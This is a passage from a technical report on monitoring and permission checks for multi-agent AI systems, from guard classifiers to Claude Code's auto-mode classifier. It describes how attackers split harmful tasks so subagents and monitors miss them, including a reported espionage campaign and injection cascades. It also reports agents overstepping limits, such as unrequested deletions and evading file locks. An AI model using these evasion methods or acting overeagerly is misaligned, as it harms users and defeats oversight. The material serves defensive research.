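*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this pattern for users who split a request on purpose. The user divides a harmful aim *h* into smaller requests *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ, which together are enough to achieve *h*, although no single one is. An orchestrator can produce the same pattern without trying to hide anything, because its job is to divide work into self-contained pieces. The subagent that looks up the timetable doesn't need the blocked number, so an orchestrator that sends only what each subagent needs will leave it out.

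When a harmful job is split among subagents, checking more messages may not help, because every message lacks the same piece of information. A classifier can judge each part correctly and still miss the harm in the whole. More checks would help if their misses were independent. Three independent checks that each catch half of all harmful messages would flag at least one message in 87.5 percent of harmful jobs (1 − 0.5³).

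In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for office software, such as stealing data or falsifying records, and had a language model split each into about six subtasks. Three guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models, then rated the subtasks one at a time and classified 96.5 to 97.3 percent of them as harmless. At six subtasks per task, that is at most 0.21 flagged subtasks per harmful task, so even if every flagged subtask came from a different task, each guard would have raised an alarm in at most about a fifth of the tasks. Human reviewers agreed with the guards' ratings at least 94 percent of the time on a sample of 150 subtasks, so the guards were not simply misjudging the subtasks.

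The agents' own refusal rates fell in much the same way. Six of the seven agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the tasks when given them whole. When the same tasks arrived in pieces, each in a fresh conversation, those agents refused any part of only 5.5 to 16.6 percent. The six include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026, so the problem isn't confined to old models. However, the tasks were deliberately split to make every piece look harmless. An orchestrator that simply divides up its work would probably leave more clues.

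### Harm that nobody asked for

The user wanted the harm in the stalking example, but splitting a task can also make an agent less alert to harm that nobody wants. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) studies this with its own benchmark, OS-Blind, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The user's instruction is harmless in all 300 tasks. In 159 of them, the agent faces a danger that is already present, such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, an ordinary-looking task leads the agent to cause the harm itself, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

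A task counts as harmful only if something harmful happens. Opening a phishing page is safe unless the agent submits personal details there. For 250 of the tasks, GPT-4o judged each run against human experts' description of the harmful outcome. Ding and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human experts on two systems. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.945 for a single agent and 0.864 for a multi-agent system. The remaining 50 tasks involve pop-ups, and the position of the agent's click determined whether a run was harmful. Every task ran three times and counted as harmful if any run was harmful, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

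The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the harmful outcome occurred, was 73.0 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone and 92.7 percent in a multi-agent system called CoAct-1. In CoAct-1, an orchestrator splits the job and an operator carries out each piece on the screen.

Apart from whether the task was split, the two set-ups differed in their models and step limits. In the system that reached 92.7 percent, GPT-5 was the orchestrator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the operator. With Sonnet in both roles, the results by category add up to about 90.7 percent, so the change of model accounts for little of the rise. A bigger concern is that CoAct-1 could take up to 25 steps and Sonnet alone only 15, which gave CoAct-1 more time to finish a harmful task.

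A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the wording. Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Sonnet alone had refused at the first step in every run, and that CoAct-1 had failed to refuse in all three of its runs. They then gave Sonnet, again working alone, three versions of the instruction:

| Instruction given to Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate on the 43 tasks |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
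| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined into one sequence | 79.1% |
| An instruction that the model reconstructed from the subtasks and the first screenshot | 86.1% |

Sonnet's refusals vary from run to run, so the first figure isn't zero. Selecting the tasks on which the two set-ups differed most also exaggerates the gap. Still, the model and the tasks were the same, and only the text changed.

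The third row matters most for designing a check. The joined subtasks contained every instruction the operator would receive, and the model could also see the screen, yet it couldn't reconstruct a wording that made the danger noticeable. In one case, Sonnet recognized an e-mail as phishing when given the user's original instruction, but downloaded and ran the attached script when given the subtasks. Collecting all of a job's delegation messages may therefore not be enough for a classifier to identify what the user was trying to do, which is a reason to give it the user's own words as well.

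The user prompts in OS-Blind are harmless by design, so there would have been nothing in them for a classifier to flag. The harm was in the environment, on a screen that isn't part of a text classifier's input. The original wording helped only because the model read it together with the screen. OS-Blind is evidence that splitting a task weakens a subagent's own judgement, which a developer might otherwise rely on as a second safeguard. It doesn't measure how well a classifier performs on delegation messages.

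Almost all refusals in CoAct-1 came from the orchestrator, before it had delegated anything. It refused more often when it had to delegate larger subtasks. Ding and colleagues took 80 tasks that had gone wrong at least once and varied how many steps the operator could spend on each subtask, keeping the total at 20. The orchestrator refused 5 of the 80 tasks when the operator was allowed two steps per subtask, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as one 20-step subtask. The operator never refused more than 2.

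The proposed explanation is that delegating a large piece of a task forces the orchestrator to write out the plan. "Log in to the bank and transfer the money" reveals the goal, while "type the username" doesn't. Larger pieces should also make harm easier to detect for a classifier that reads the delegation message, although the experiment didn't test one. If so, developers who want to screen delegated tasks have a reason to prefer a few large delegations to many small ones. Even with large delegations, 65 of the 80 tasks got past the orchestrator.

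A check that has access to the screen can do better than one limited to text, but it may also refuse ordinary tasks. MirrorGuard, a safety system that monitors an agent's screen and reasoning, cut the attack success rate on 50 hard tasks from 100 to 24 percent for one small open model, but only from 96 to 70 percent for another. With the first model, it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks from a different benchmark, so part of its success came from refusing almost everything that looked doubtful.

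The Claude models in OS-Blind date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Claude 4.5 Opus, the most careful model in the study, had an attack success rate of 48.0 percent on its own, but Ding and colleagues report no multi-agent result for it. The low refusal rates that Kothamasu and colleagues found for Opus 5 suggest that newer models are still much less cautious when a task arrives in pieces. But the tasks in that study were harmful from the start, so the results can't show how far the failure in OS-Blind persists.

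### Joining the steps back together

If individual steps look harmless, a natural remedy is to classify them together. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,653 cases, each pairing a harmful objective with a series of steps that look reasonable individually. They gave four guard models the first step alone, then the first two steps joined, and so on up to the full series. The table shows the percentage of cases that each guard model classified as unsafe.

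| Text the guard read | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Qwen3Guard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 4.11 | 2.30 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| First two steps | 11.61 | 5.28 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| First three steps | 22.04 | 11.46 | 9.52 | 10.32 |
| First four steps (long cases only) | 34.95 | 22.92 | 21.37 | 22.22 |
| All steps | 27.03 | 16.59 | 15.30 | 16.21 |

The best guard flagged 4.11 percent of the cases when given only the first step and 27.03 percent when given all the steps together, so it still missed almost three quarters.

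The four-step row covers only the 1,296 of 2,653 cases that have four or more steps, while the other rows cover every case. Long cases may be easier to recognize, so the drop from 34.95 percent at four steps to 27.03 percent for all steps does not show whether a fifth or sixth step makes the guards do worse.

Joining the steps helps these guards, but not nearly enough. Making the guard larger didn't help. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored within 1.3 points of one another, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the training data is the bottleneck. The guards may also miss harm because they read only the text of the task, not the files the agent opened or the commands it ran. In some cases, even the complete text may contain too little information to identify the harm.

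A separate test supports that suspicion. A judge model was given the harmful objective in advance and read the agent's actions in runs of one open model in an agent program called OpenClaw. It found harm in 29.93 percent of runs after the first step and in 68.08 percent after the third. Real guardrails are not given the objective, so the judge had an unfair advantage, but the figures show how much of the harm appears only once the agent is at work.

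The results for the guards don't include a false-positive rate. A guard that flags 27 percent of harmful cases is somewhat useful if it flags 1 percent of harmless ones, but almost useless if it flags 25 percent. The guards are also fairly old (Llama Guard 3 is from 2024 and Qwen3Guard from 2025), and the benchmark's designers wrote the steps, not an orchestrator.

### Training a classifier on agent traces

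One defense of these guards is that they weren't trained for this task. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), most guard models learn from single unsafe messages and perform poorly on traces, which are records of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. To judge a trace, a guard has to look for harmful content and also for actions that don't match what was authorized or that follow an instruction from the wrong source.

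In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a guard for this purpose. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in several forms: a user's prompt, an assistant's reply, a conversation, a trace of one agent, and a trace of several agents working together. They retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6B) on this material.

The training has three parts. The first teaches the model to label each item safe or unsafe, as usual. The second, called contrastive learning, pulls together the model's internal representations of different forms of the same case if they have the same label, and pushes those of other cases away, so that the model learns to ignore the format. The third penalizes the model when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and, less heavily, when its confidence is lower.

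The main test for agents was ATBench, a collection of long agent traces in a format that the training data didn't contain. Results are in F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | F1 on ATBench |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 7.30 |
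| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B, before the new training | 9.83 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 8.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.89 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.52 |

An F1 of 9.83 means that precision or recall was below 10 percent. After the new training, the same small model scored 66.40, about level with GPT-5.2. Only AgentDoG, a guard designed for agent traces, scored higher, at 71.10. Much of the gain came from ordinary training on the different forms, which raised the score to 46.67 without the other two parts of the new training. This fits the idea that the guards do poorly because of the forms of text they were trained on.

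UniGuard also remained almost as good at classifying ordinary prompts and replies, with its F1 falling by an average of 0.35 points across eight tests. A company could therefore use one classifier for both user prompts and agent traces, provided it gives the classifier the trace and not just the latest message. On ATBench, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 49.20 to 7.93 points, which makes its confidence more useful in a system that blocks clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a person.

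An F1 of 66.40 means that either at least a third of the harmful traces got through or at least a third of the alarms were false. F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test, and precision would be lower on real traffic, where harmful jobs are rare. The training data is synthetic, and Pham and colleagues make no claim about new kinds of failure that arise between agents.

Timing is also a problem, because when the orchestrator delegates its first task, the trace contains the user's request and the orchestrator's own steps, but nothing the subagent has done. A guard that relies on the subagent's actions for evidence therefore can't stop the task before it starts.

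### Monitoring a job as it unfolds

A sequential monitor handles the timing by judging the job again at every step, using everything that has happened so far. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors of this kind on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. For the part on split requests, they started from 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests. The harmful series had three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. The language model Gemma 4 played the agent and made up the tools' results.

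The table compares four monitors that use Gemma 4. Each gives a transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. AUC, the area under the curve of catch rate against false-positive rate, is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two percentage columns show results when each monitor may flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

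| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split requests | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; judges the action in it | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Everything so far; judges what the requests add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Everything so far; judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
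| Relevant quotations that a first model call picks out of the record | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

Reading the whole record cut the share of harmful transcripts that went unflagged from 21.6 to 4.4 percent. This is the best evidence so far that accumulated context can make up for the information lost when a task is split. Even the monitor that read one message at a time did far better than the guards in AgentHazard, but its conditions were easier. It read the agent's messages and tool calls, while the guards read only the text of the task, and it had a new chance to detect harm with every message.

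The timing results are less encouraging. Pramod and colleagues count a first flag as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that achieves the overall aim. On split requests, no monitor's first flag was timely in more than half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the failures were early flags, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is better than a late one for preventing damage, but it stops a job when there is little to justify stopping it. Some of the early flags missed the window only narrowly. Allowing four extra messages before the window raised the timely share by 14 to 27 points for the monitors they rechecked.

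Accuracy depended as much on what the monitor judged as on how much it read. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged what the requests would accomplish together did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.521. The harmless transcripts in that part of the benchmark also contain hostile instructions, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that reacts to the hostile text flags both harmful and harmless transcripts. The monitor that judged the agent's current action, given the same record, reached 0.985.

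The second approach suits delegation well. The delegation message is one of the orchestrator's actions, so a monitor can check it against the whole record before the subagent starts. In the stalking example, the monitor would receive "find out when the running club trains" along with the blocked number. Nobody has yet measured this, since the benchmark has only one agent.

Monitors that judge actions still make many mistakes. Most of the models used as monitors flagged between 28 and 48 percent of the transcripts in which nothing bad happens because the agent refuses as soon as the job turns harmful. The 10 percent limit on false positives is also lenient. If one job in a hundred is harmful, a monitor that flags 10 percent of harmless jobs and catches 95.6 percent of harmful ones raises about ten false alarms for every harmful job it catches. Because the transcripts are synthetic and nobody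 in them tries to evade the monitor, a determined attacker would probably evade it more often than these figures suggest.

Showing a monitor more of the history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues on an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history failed to catch it, and the only one that succeeded kept a running tally of suspicious signs. They also cite a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they see less. The monitor in the last row of the table was inspired by that finding. It picks out the relevant passages and then judges only those, and it had the best timing on split requests.

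### Which tasks belong to the same job

All of these monitors depend on identifying which messages belong together. One way to do this is to keep a record for each user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a stateful defence that reviews a user's stored requests and the replies to them, and blocks the user if together they indicate misuse. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a more selective version, which searches earlier requests for any that seem to serve the same purpose as the current one, then gives a classifier the current request and the matches together.

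According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), such defences work when they can see the whole interaction. But if someone splits a job across identities that the service can't link, no defence that sees only the separate requests can both stop persistent attackers and leave ordinary users alone. To do both, it needs something more, such as a reliable way to link the requests or control over what happens to the answers.

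When delegation happens inside a single product, the platform starts each subagent and knows which orchestrator requested it. In OpenAI's hosted interface, for example, the address `/root/branch_cleanup` shows where the subagent belongs. A provider that runs both the orchestrator and the subagents therefore has no technical reason to judge each task in isolation. Connecting the tasks is harder when the orchestrator runs on someone else's computer and sends the provider a stream of separate requests.

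### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have already used divided tasks in a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

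The attackers had built a framework in which Claude acted as the orchestrator, dividing the operation into technical tasks for Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the subagents didn't know the larger purpose. The stalking example follows the same pattern, but here the attackers set it up deliberately. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the cover story and the splitting, so we can't tell from this case whether splitting alone would have been enough.

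Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported scepticism about that claim. The doubts are about how much the AI did by itself, so they have less bearing on how the attackers divided the tasks.

The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them, but by then they had broken into some of their targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It has since improved its cyberattack classifiers, and it said in its report that it was working on earlier detection and on ways to investigate large attacks whose parts are spread out.

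## Checking a delegated task against what the user asked for

An authorization check compares the delegated task with the user's request, which remains the best record of what the user wanted however the orchestrator splits the job. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain why this comparison is necessary. According to the theory, whether it is proper to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a doctor may send a test result to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

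Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, apply the theory to what agents do. The terms are the user's mandate, meaning what the user has consented to and any limits the user has set. They wrote 4,200 pairs of e-mails to an assistant that can send replies. In each pair, one e-mail claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, and the other makes no such claim. The user asks the assistant either to reply or only to summarize, in which case any reply oversteps the mandate. The same e-mails appear under both requests, so their text can't determine whether a reply is permitted.

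Two detectors from Meta that read only the e-mail performed near chance at identifying e-mails that claimed authority, with AUC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 (chance is 0.5). Giving a model the user's request as well doesn't guarantee that it will follow the request. Llama 3.3 70B had both the request and the e-mail, and still replied about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. A check therefore needs both the user's words and strict rules for interpreting them.

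Claude Code's auto mode is a working check of this kind that covers delegation. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how the mode began as a research preview that developers had to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, and interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in it on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes in a correction dated 12 November that non-interactive runs, programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK and organizations with a special configuration for US health data start in manual mode.

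### Which actions reach the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and whatever the user's own rules allow | Run at once |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Run at once, since the user can review the changes in version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent | Wait for the classifier |

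A standing rule that pre-approves subagents would bypass the third tier, so Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, along with rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Narrower rules stay in force. Git, the version-control program in the branch example, deletes a remote branch with a variant of `git push`, so a programmer who has pre-approved every `git push` may have pre-approved deletions too. The classifier would then review the delegation message but not the commands that follow from it. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends these narrower shell rules as well.

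The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs without a second check. If it flags the action, a second stage gives the model the same material and changes only the final instruction, which now tells it to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage can clear the flagged action.

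### What the classifier reads

At launch the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's prose or the results of its tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved an action earlier. It removes tool results because hostile text enters an agent's context mainly through them, and the classifier rarely needs them. If an agent tries to send passwords to an outside website because a file contained instructions to do so, the classifier can block the action without reading the file, since the user never asked for it. But the classifier then can't trace where a detail came from. When an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

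Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when the prose and the tool results were included. With only the tool calls, it had the lowest false-negative rate of all, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. It could still recognize dangerous actions, but it couldn't tell which actions the user had permitted without seeing the user's words.

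Delegation is an awkward case for this design because the task is a tool argument, which the classifier reads, but also prose that the orchestrator wrote. An orchestrator that has misread the request might write "the user wants the old remote branches gone" in the task, and Anthropic otherwise strips out claims like that. The classifier also sees the user's actual words and can detect the difference, but the protection against persuasion is still weaker for a delegation message than for a shell command.

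Anthropic has since changed what the classifier sees. It now also reads CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, but no longer sees read-only lookups among the tool calls. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs a status check on the repository and gives the classifier the result. The agent doesn't write that report, so it can't slant it. These details apply when Claude Code itself sends the action for review. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the model request, and Claude Code blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict.

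### What counts as permission

The classifier's prompt instructs it to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A user message such as "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

Agents don't always make that distinction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with one model playing the user and three recent models as the agent. When the user only asked questions, Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the next model. In another scenario, the agent needs to edit a file that is locked against changes. After CLAUDE.md explicitly prohibited getting around the lock, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 did not. A written limit restrains some agents and not others, which is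 a reason to have a separate model read the limit too. Lim and Neo didn't test auto mode or any Claude model.

Anthropic now ranks the classifier's rules in four levels:

- A hard block applies whatever the user has asked for. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the user's environment.
- A soft block stops other risky actions, such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history.
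- An exception lifts a soft block for routine work, such as installing software that the project already lists.
- Explicit intent lifts any remaining soft block, if the user's message directly and specifically describes the exact action.

A hard block is a harm check, since no permission can lift it. The soft blocks and the explicit-intent rule check authorization. Under these rules, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Even "you can force-push" is too general, because the user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

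Users can also restrict what the agent may do. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, until the user lifts the limit in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs and doesn't depend on the conversation.

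### Three checks on one delegation

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example types "clean up old branches" in auto mode, and the orchestrator tries to start a subagent with the task "Delete every remote branch whose name starts with 'feature/'."

The classifier first compares the programmer's four-word request with the orchestrator's order before the subagent is created. In the incident behind the example, the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, and Anthropic's reasons for blocking the deletion apply equally to an order to delete. The current default rules also forbid deleting a lasting resource that Claude didn't create in the session, unless the user named it. So the classifier should refuse the delegation, and the orchestrator can ask the programmer which branches to delete.

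If the classifier allows the instruction, each action the subagent takes still goes through the same tiers, stages and rules as the orchestrator's own actions. Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's definition, so a subagent can't exempt itself from these checks. The deletion command therefore reaches the classifier, unless a rule such as the one for `git push` lets it bypass the classifier.

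But the second check has a weaker basis for its decision. Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's order takes the place of the user's message, and it explicitly describes the deletion. A classifier that applies the explicit-intent rule to this order may well conclude that the user asked for the deletion. A vaguer order could give the second check a better basis. If the orchestrator had just passed on "clean up old branches", the classifier would again be comparing a vague request with a destructive command.

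The two checks don't fail independently, because an order that the first check misses becomes evidence of permission at the second. If each missed 17 percent of bad actions independently, only about 3 percent would get past both (0.17 × 0.17), but the actual share can't be assumed to be that low.

An ordinary subagent also does not know about any limits the orchestrator left out of the task, and it is likely to judge requests less well without the history. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested models on requests outside the kind of work a user had delegated, when the user had not said what was excluded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of these requests with no history and 7.0 percent after handling some legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2 to 24.5 percent.

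The third check runs when the subagent finishes. The classifier reads the subagent's entire action history and, according to Anthropic, its final report. In the example, it would find 41 deletions on the shared server. It can't refuse anything at this point, so it attaches a security warning to the report and passes both to the orchestrator. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with an instruction for the orchestrator to verify the work before relying on it.

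Anthropic added the return check mainly for subagents that are compromised by prompt injection partway through a task. In those cases, a warning can still keep the orchestrator from acting on a corrupted report. In the branch example, the orchestrator can at least tell the programmer, whose colleagues may have their own copies.

The classifier also reviews later orders to a running subagent before Claude Code delivers them. However, Anthropic's list of default exceptions includes messages between agents working together in one session, and these exceptions lift soft blocks. A later order to delete the branches might therefore pass more easily than the same order in the first task. The check on the subagent's commands would then determine whether the deletion goes ahead.

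### The launch evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
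|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95 percent of the first stage's false alarms. It also lets through about 11 percent of the overeager actions the first stage caught, raising the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. The tradeoff is understandable for a tool that people leave running for hours. The first stage alone, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent, would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. Adding the second stage lowers the rate to 0.4 percent, or about 40 calls.

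The 17 percent figure comes from about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) also objects that vendors' own tests cover a single agent on a closed set of cases.

Starting a subagent is one of the actions the classifier reviews, but Anthropic doesn't break these figures down by type of action, so the miss rate for delegation messages could be higher or lower than 17 percent.

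In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but treated something the user had said as permission for it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but every attempt did more harm than good.

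These mistakes matter for delegation because an orchestrator starts from the user's request and works out the details, so its orders nearly always have some connection with the request. The order to delete remote branches is related to "clean up old branches", so a classifier that checks only for a connection will approve it.

Some of these errors may be unavoidable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a simple limit for any policy that decides whether to act. Take two situations that look identical after every available verification, and suppose that an action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. Any policy must then allow the action with the same probability *p* in both. In the bad situation it fails with probability *p*, and in the good one it wrongly blocks with probability 1 − *p*:

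- chance of a miss + chance of a false alarm = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

Stricter settings only replace one kind of error with another. The proof concerns an attacker who imitates a legitimate context, but the same arithmetic applies to two honest programmers who both type "clean up old branches" when only one means to include the remote branches. Only more information can distinguish the two cases, and the easiest way to get it is to ask the user. The proof doesn't establish how often such pairs occur, which depends on what the system can verify. The classifier's tendency to mistake a related remark for consent is a different problem, because in those cases the user's words do show that permission is missing.

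### The figures from August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports new tests comparing the classifier with the people it replaces. Users were approving 97 percent of permission requests by the time of the change. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

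The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers had little reason to be careful because the code wasn't theirs. The commands were also clearly dangerous and unrelated to what the tester wanted. Overeager actions are harder to recognize because they look like part of the job. The August post gives no new miss rate for these actions, so the 89 percent doesn't replace the launch figure.

A second comparison uses real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out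 of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure. Riskier work in the manually approved sessions may therefore explain part of the difference.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt-injection test. In 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent. Because the models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, the test provides very little evidence of how well the classifier works.

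Anthropic confirms that outside testers at Apollo Research, an AI safety company, got attacks past the classifier. It also confirms that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements.

None of the August figures covers delegations separately either. The controlled study tested commands, and the comparison of flagged sessions counts harmful actions without breaking them down by agent.

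### When the user asked for it but not for its effects

A request can match the user's words exactly and still do something the user never wanted. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to run a database migration with a particular command. The agent runs the command, which also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed it, which was reasonable for an authorization check because the user had asked for that command. As in the OS-Blind benchmark, the danger was in the environment, not the request.

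Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that first runs each shell command in an isolated container with the network off. A language model then compares a short report of what the command did with the user's task. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly destroys a file, each with a harmless counterpart that has the same request and command.

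| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The auto mode results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The runs without approval also took place outside Claude Code. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same program, agent and approving model.

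Giving the approving model more of the conversation was a poor substitute for showing it a command's effects. Without Caper's report, a model that read only the command left 44.1 percent of the YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed and blocked 52.0 percent of the harmless twins. With the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6 percent, but the model blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. It blocked more of both kinds of task without getting better at telling them apart. With both the dialogue and the report, it left 7.8 percent harmed and blocked 1.0 percent of the twins.

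A delegation message has no observable effects until the subagent acts on it. If the orchestrator delegates "run the database migration", a check on that message can confirm that the user asked for a migration, but it can't show whether the migration will delete tables. Only a check on the subagent's commands could detect that, and only if it can determine what the commands do.

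## Checking messages against each agent's role

An authorization check needs the user's request, but after two or three rounds of delegation that request may be missing from the conversation. A role check relies instead on the jobs of the sender and receiver, which a developer can write down in advance. It can also expose an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because that agent may start sending messages unrelated to its job.

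### How an injected instruction spreads

In a system with several agents, one agent can read a hostile text and another can do the damage. Sharma and King (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, call this Agent Cascading Injection, in which a malicious input takes over one agent and the effects spread to the agents that trust its output.

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, write an agent's message as a function of four inputs:

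- *m* = π(*I*, *P*, *M*, *T*)

Here π is the language model, *I* is the instruction the agent received, *P* is its role description, *M* is its memory and *T* is its set of tools. In a chain of agents, the first agent's message *m* becomes the second agent's instruction *I*. Any hostile text the first agent reads can therefore shape the second agent's instruction, even if the second agent never sees that text.

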